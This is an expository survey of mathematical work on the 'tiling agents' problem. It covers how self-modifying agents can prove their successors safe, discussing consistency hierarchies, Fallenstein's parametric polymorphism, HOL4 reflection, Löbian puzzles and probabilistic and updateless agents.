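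Between consistency and full soundness there are intermediate degrees of trust. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, and 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. A 1-consistent theory has no false Π2 theorems. If it proved that every request eventually gets an answer, and some request never did, then "this request never gets an answer" would be a true Π1 sentence that the theory contradicts. The converse also holds, and in the same way 2-consistency amounts to having no false Π3 theorems. The boundary lies between these two properties:

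| Each theory proves the next one sound for | Example of such a sentence | Can a program list an endless sequence of theories that are themselves sound for these sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 sentences | The world is never destroyed | Yes, and the theories can be sound for all sentences |
| Π2 sentences | Every request eventually gets an answer | Yes, but the theories in the known construction have other false theorems |
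| Π3 sentences | Every fault is eventually repaired for good | No |
| All sentences | | No |

Pakhomov and Walsh proved both the positive result for Π2 and the negative one for Π3. For the negative result, let D be the sentence "some program lists an endless sequence of theories, the first of which is 2-consistent, and each theory proves the next one 2-consistent". They reason in a weak theory of arithmetic with D as an extra axiom. Let T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on be such a sequence. If T_0 is removed, each remaining theory still proves the next one 2-consistent. This fact is expressed by a Π2 sentence, since it says that for every theory there is a proof. The sentence is true and T_0 is 2-consistent, so T_0 is consistent with it. T_0 also proves that T_1, the first theory in the shortened sequence, is 2-consistent. These two statements imply D, so T_0 is consistent with D. The weak theory with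 D therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false.

This proof breaks down for 1-consistent theories, because such a theory can contradict a true Π2 sentence.

The button story leads to the same boundary. In the story, the Π2 sentence "Every later agent has a proof that lets it leave the button alone" is true. Each theory in the sequence proves its negation, so none of them is 2-consistent. The reasoning in the story requires no more trust in the next theory than a proof of that theory's 2-consistency provides.

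For the positive result, Pakhomov and Walsh used a countdown that never reaches zero. The sentence that defines the nth theory states that a certain fragment of PA proves a falsehood by some proof with code number p, and that one can add soundness for Π2 sentences p−n times, starting from a weak theory. Because PA is sound, no such proof exists, and each theory can rule out p = 0, p = 1 and every other particular number. So p must be larger than any given n, and the countdown can always continue for another step. These theories are unsound because they assert that the proof exists, but they prove no false Π2 sentences.

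This does not show that an agent with a Π2 goal could build successors forever. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem is about theories, and an agent using one of these theories would reason from a false axiom when choosing its actions. The negative result has a clearer implication for a line of agents in which each computes its successor's axioms from its own and must prove them sound for Π3 sentences. A program could list all the theories in such a line, so if the line is endless, the first theory has a false Π3 theorem.

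### Sequences beyond the reach of a program

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether endless sequences of 2-consistent theories exist if no program has to list them. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on whether the formula describing the sequence specifies each theory's axioms directly or names a program that lists those axioms. The choice makes no difference for a listable sequence, because each theory can prove which theory the listing gives next. For other sequences, a theory may prove that whatever fits the description is 2-consistent without being able to prove what fits it.

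They obtained endless sequences with both kinds of description, and at every higher level of consistency. Their constructions adapt Visser's by replacing the condition "no contradiction in ZF so far" with, roughly, the condition that all sentences of a certain form with proofs up to n are true, which no program can check in general. They also showed that somewhat simpler descriptions of each kind are impossible.

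It seems unlikely that an agent could use these sequences. Its successor's code would contain a definite list of axioms, and the agent would have to prove that this list fits the description before applying its theorem. If the agent could do this at every step, and compute each list from the one before, a program could list the sequence, contrary to Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem.

Pakhomov and Walsh considered extensions of ACA0 with no false theorems of the form "for every set of numbers X, P holds", where P refers only to numbers and X. There is no endless sequence of such theories in which each proves that the next has no false theorems of this form, not even a sequence that no program can list.

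All known endless sequences, including those for consistency alone, depend on self-reference and similar devices. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, observes that the "natural" theories mathematicians arrive at in practice, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, show no endless descent in consistency strength. Nobody has proved this, because "natural theory" has no precise definition. If the pattern holds, an agent that accepted only natural theories for its successors, and had to prove each one consistent, would run out after finitely many rewrites.

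## Keeping one theory by changing what the agent must prove

In all these sequences, a successor reasons in a different theory from its parent. The alternative is to keep one theory for the whole line of agents and change what a parent must prove about its successor.

(The shared theory could also be too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, so an agent using one would give up much of elementary arithmetic.)

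### A theory with an unknown constant

Fallenstein's theory Tκ consists of T, which we can take to be PA, and a constant κ that stands for some unspecified natural number. It also has an axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with κ−1 in place of κ.

The axiom refers to Tκ itself, but the subtraction prevents the inconsistency that a theory's own full soundness schema would cause. We can show this by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then so are all the theorems. When κ is n+1, the new axioms state only that the theorems are true when κ is n, so the new axioms are true too. The axioms are therefore true whatever number κ stands for.

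Substituting 0 = 1 for φ shows that Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent", so by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that κ > 0. Tκ also proves no theorems of ordinary arithmetic that T does not. If a theorem does not mention κ, we can replace κ with 0 throughout its proof, which makes the new axioms trivial and leaves a proof in T.

An agent whose goal does not mention κ gains nothing from Tκ, because it can trust its successor's proofs only if κ > 0. Fallenstein therefore also changed the goal, so that before acting an agent must prove that the world will stay safe for the next κ steps.

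Suppose that at time t a parent is deciding whether to build a successor, which will choose its own act at time t+1. Both reason in Tκ. The parent has to prove that the world will be safe from t+1 to t+κ. The successor will act only on a proof that the world will be safe from t+2 to t+1+κ. The parent reasons as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps to cover and nothing to prove. So suppose that κ > 0.
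2. The world will be safe at t+1. The parent can check this directly, since the successor will not yet have acted.
3. If the successor performs an act at t+1, Tκ proves that the act keeps the world safe from t+2 to t+1+κ.
4. By the axiom, this is true with κ−1 in place of κ, so the act keeps the world safe from t+2 to t+κ.
5. By 2 and 4, the world will be safe from t+1 to t+κ.

If κ is 3, for instance, the successor's proof covers t+2, t+3 and t+4. The parent can rely on that proof only for t+2 and t+3, but it doesn't need t+4, because its own three steps end at t+3.

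The argument works at any other time too, so the successor can build another agent with the same theory and the same criterion, and the line never has to end. An outsider who knows that Tκ is true for every value of κ can conclude that the world will be safe for any number of steps, and hence forever. The agent cannot conclude this, because it has to treat κ as some finite number and cannot prove that the number is not 0. Nate Soares explained the agent's position in the discussion of Squark's *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014), a forum post that tried to extend the method. The agent thinks that its line may become inconsistent after step κ, but this does not matter for its goal, which does not extend beyond that step.

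The method requires a goal that divides into time steps. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button between t and t+κ. The agent has to allow for κ = 0, which leaves only the present moment, so it presses the button at once. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent cannot wait even if it has a good reason to. Soares reported that Fallenstein had a stronger version with ordinals, which could express goals such as doing something eventually while leaving the deadline open for a time.

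Squark attempted something similar by letting κ stand for an ordinal, but found a mistake in the proof. The soundness axiom subtracts one from κ, but a limit ordinal such as ω has no predecessor. Squark's earlier version used ordinary numbers and gave the agent a black box that answers yes whenever the agent asks whether κ is larger than some n. Squark said this version loses no proof strength but can fall into the procrastination paradox. The paradox disappears if any failure to reach the goal must show up by some finite time.

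Fallenstein called the general method parametric polymorphism, and at least one version of it loses strength. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a note by Fallenstein titled *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*. In the version above, however, parent and successor have exactly the same theorems.

### A version in a theorem prover

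Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), applied the idea to HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If no update can alter the replacement mechanism, the designers need to establish only once that the logic proves nothing false. If updates can alter it, each version needs a reason to trust the proofs that later versions will accept.

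Fallenstein and Kumar first wrote software that takes a sentence φ and produces a theorem of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". The theorem involves two copies of HOL. The outer copy is the logic in which HOL4 checks the theorem, and the inner copy is a mathematical object that they defined within the outer one. Earlier work had shown that everything the inner copy proves is true in all its models. The software constructs a model in which the terms in φ have the same meanings as in the outer copy, so if φ is true in the model, φ itself is true.

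Because of Gödel's theorem, the construction needs an assumption that HOL cannot prove. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is a stronger assumption than necessary. Such a cardinal is an uncountable size of infinity that one cannot reach from smaller sizes by forming power sets or by combining fewer, smaller sets.

Proofs in the inner copy cannot use this assumption, so the theorem justifies only one round of trust. If the outer copy assumes n+1 inaccessible cardinals, it can trust inner proofs that assume n of them. This gives the same finite chain, with cardinals in place of soundness schemas.

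To avoid the chain, Fallenstein and Kumar let the number of cardinals vary, as κ does. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v and the updated versions it permits behave safely for t updates. A system installs v only if it has a proof of

for every t: if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Given such a proof, the outer copy can conclude that Safe(t, v) holds if there are t+1 such cardinals, one more than the inner proof assumed. But the original system is safe for t+1 updates if every v it might install is safe for t, so there is also one fewer update to cover. The two differences cancel, and the proof about v can use the same argument for v's own successors. Fallenstein and Kumar called this model polymorphism because the proof may use a different model for each t.

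Concluding that the original system is safe for any number of updates requires accepting t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. Assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists is sufficient, though much stronger than necessary. A Mahlo cardinal κ is inaccessible and has κ inaccessible cardinals below it. The designer makes this assumption once, and the updates do not weaken it. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection theorems, with about 1,800 lines of code for the basic automation, but left a working self-modifying system for later.

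Fallenstein and Kumar compared their approach with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its whole proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker proves only what the old one could. Their method could instead require a proof that the new checker's theorems are true, which would allow a checker that proves more than the old one.

### Comparing a successor with its parent

A simpler rule comes from cousin_it's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), another forum post. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or, after being shown the source code of a program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of successors that starts from X. X can consult an oracle that tells it whether PA proves a given sentence.

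X would win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but both rules are too restrictive. X would also win by accepting Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner, but the Löbian obstacle would then prevent X from accepting itself.

Suppose instead that X accepts Y exactly when PA proves the sentence S, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program, even one that refuses chocolate. By the definition of a winner, if X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner too. PA therefore proves that if X accepts Y, then S is true. Since X accepts Y exactly when PA proves S, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves S for every Y.

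The post's solution is for X to accept Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. So PA has to prove that for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y. X accepts itself, because the condition is trivial when Y is X, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer works, because if X accepts Y and X cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n−1.

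X takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. Since PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose within two steps. The programs it accepts therefore cannot lose within two steps, so X cannot lose within three, and so on.

This argument uses the soundness of PA, and PA cannot prove that X is a winner. A winner has to reject any program that refuses chocolate, and X rejects a program only if PA fails to prove some sentence, so if PA proved that X was a winner, it would prove its own consistency. PA+1 can carry out the argument, so a designer who trusts PA+1 can build a line of programs that use PA forever. None of these programs can prove that it is safe, but each can prove that its successor is no worse than itself.

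In *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, a companion post, the agent keeps a slightly stronger theory, PA plus Con(PA). In each round it has to answer a hard mathematical question and design a successor. Before it looks at the question, it uses the stronger theory to choose a helper program. The helper then answers the question using proofs in PA and names the original agent as the successor. The next agent makes the same calculation before seeing its own question, so it chooses the same helper. The parent can repeat this calculation itself, so it does not have to trust unseen proofs in the stronger theory.

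The author suspected this was only a roundabout way for the agent to copy itself, but could not say which principle it broke. One reader pointed out that a successor could use the stronger theory only in ways its parent could predict, which might severely limit self-improvement.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returned to the chocolate problem and changed the definition of a good program. A program is now good if

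it takes the chocolate, and for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good.

The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma lets us construct it. Let X take the chocolate and accept Y whenever T proves Y is good. To show that X is good, T must show that whenever it proves Y good, it proves Y good. This is trivial, so X accepts itself.

If T is sound, every good program is a winner. A good program accepts only programs that T proves are good, so those programs are good and take the chocolate, and the same holds for their successors. This argument cannot be carried out within T, because it relies on T's soundness. A parent that accepts X has a proof that X will take the chocolate, but for the programs X will accept, the parent has only a proof that such proofs will exist.

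X accepts every program that T can prove to be a winner in the original sense. It does not accept a program that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because T would have to trust its own proofs to show that this program is good. Payor called the method brittle, since it works only because the successor looks for exactly the kind of proof that the definition mentions. He credited the idea to a commenter named Giles, who had suggested it 13 years earlier.

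### Agents that use probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, proposed a way for a reasoner to have beliefs about its own beliefs. Yudkowsky announced the result that year in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about these probabilities. If it gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that it does so, though it need not know the exact probability.

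This small uncertainty avoids the usual paradox. The sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%" is true if the reasoner gives it 29% and false if the reasoner gives it 30%. Under Christiano's scheme, the reasoner gives it 30% but cannot tell whether its own figure is slightly above or slightly below that. It thinks there is about a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30%, but it is certain that the figure is above 29.99%.

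Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that such an assignment exists, but the proof gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky said they had not yet shown whether a self-modifying agent could use it to overcome the Löbian obstacle. One commenter gave an example where the scheme leads to a bad decision. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 10%", which the scheme assigns a probability of 10%. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it should be worth 9. Option B always pays 5. But if the agent is certain to choose B, the scheme hardly restricts what the agent believes would happen if it chose A. The agent can believe that G would probably be true in that case, and choose B for that reason.

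Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox arises in this scheme because a coherent assignment of probabilities can give probability 1 to "someone will eventually press the button" and probability 0 to a press at each particular time. This is coherent because no finite set of these statements is contradictory. An agent that is certain of a later press then has no reason to act now.

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but it remained open whether agents that reason probabilistically would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that, under certain assumptions, agents that maximise expected utility would. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In each situation, such an agent does what it would have committed to doing before it knew which situation it would face. For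 these agents, tiling means never strictly preferring to modify themselves.

The easiest case is an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the agent can get any result that self-modification would give by choosing the modified behaviour from the start. But this agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

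An agent that chooses one response at a time does have to trust its later choices, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. Demski and colleagues first excluded such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each action in that policy. They found the resulting theorem unsatisfying because it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

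Their main theorem has five more specific assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth as much as an act that looks the same from outside, given that the agent would make the fixed response anyway.
- The agent expects at least as much from letting its later self choose the best response as from the best combination of present and later acts that it can name.
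- The agent is certain that the response its later self judges best also fits best with its own best present act.
- The agent is certain that its later self will use the same decision rule, though it need not know what that self will choose.

The proof starts from any self-modification. By the second assumption, it is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act now and some later response. By the third, the agent does at least as well if its later self chooses the best response from such a combination. By the last two, its later self will choose that response anyway. So the agent can do at least as well with an ordinary act. (It may still be indifferent, and then nothing in the theorem prevents it from modifying itself.)

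Demski and colleagues called the limits on self-modification severe. They also considered the third assumption rather strong, since it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

These results set aside the proof requirement and do not show how to meet it without losing strength. The agents compare expected utilities, so no theory's axioms have to become weaker. They need confidence in their later choices instead of the soundness schema, and the theorem assumes they have it. Demski and colleagues hope to derive this confidence from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. But its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an agent that acts on the commitments it would have made at the start.
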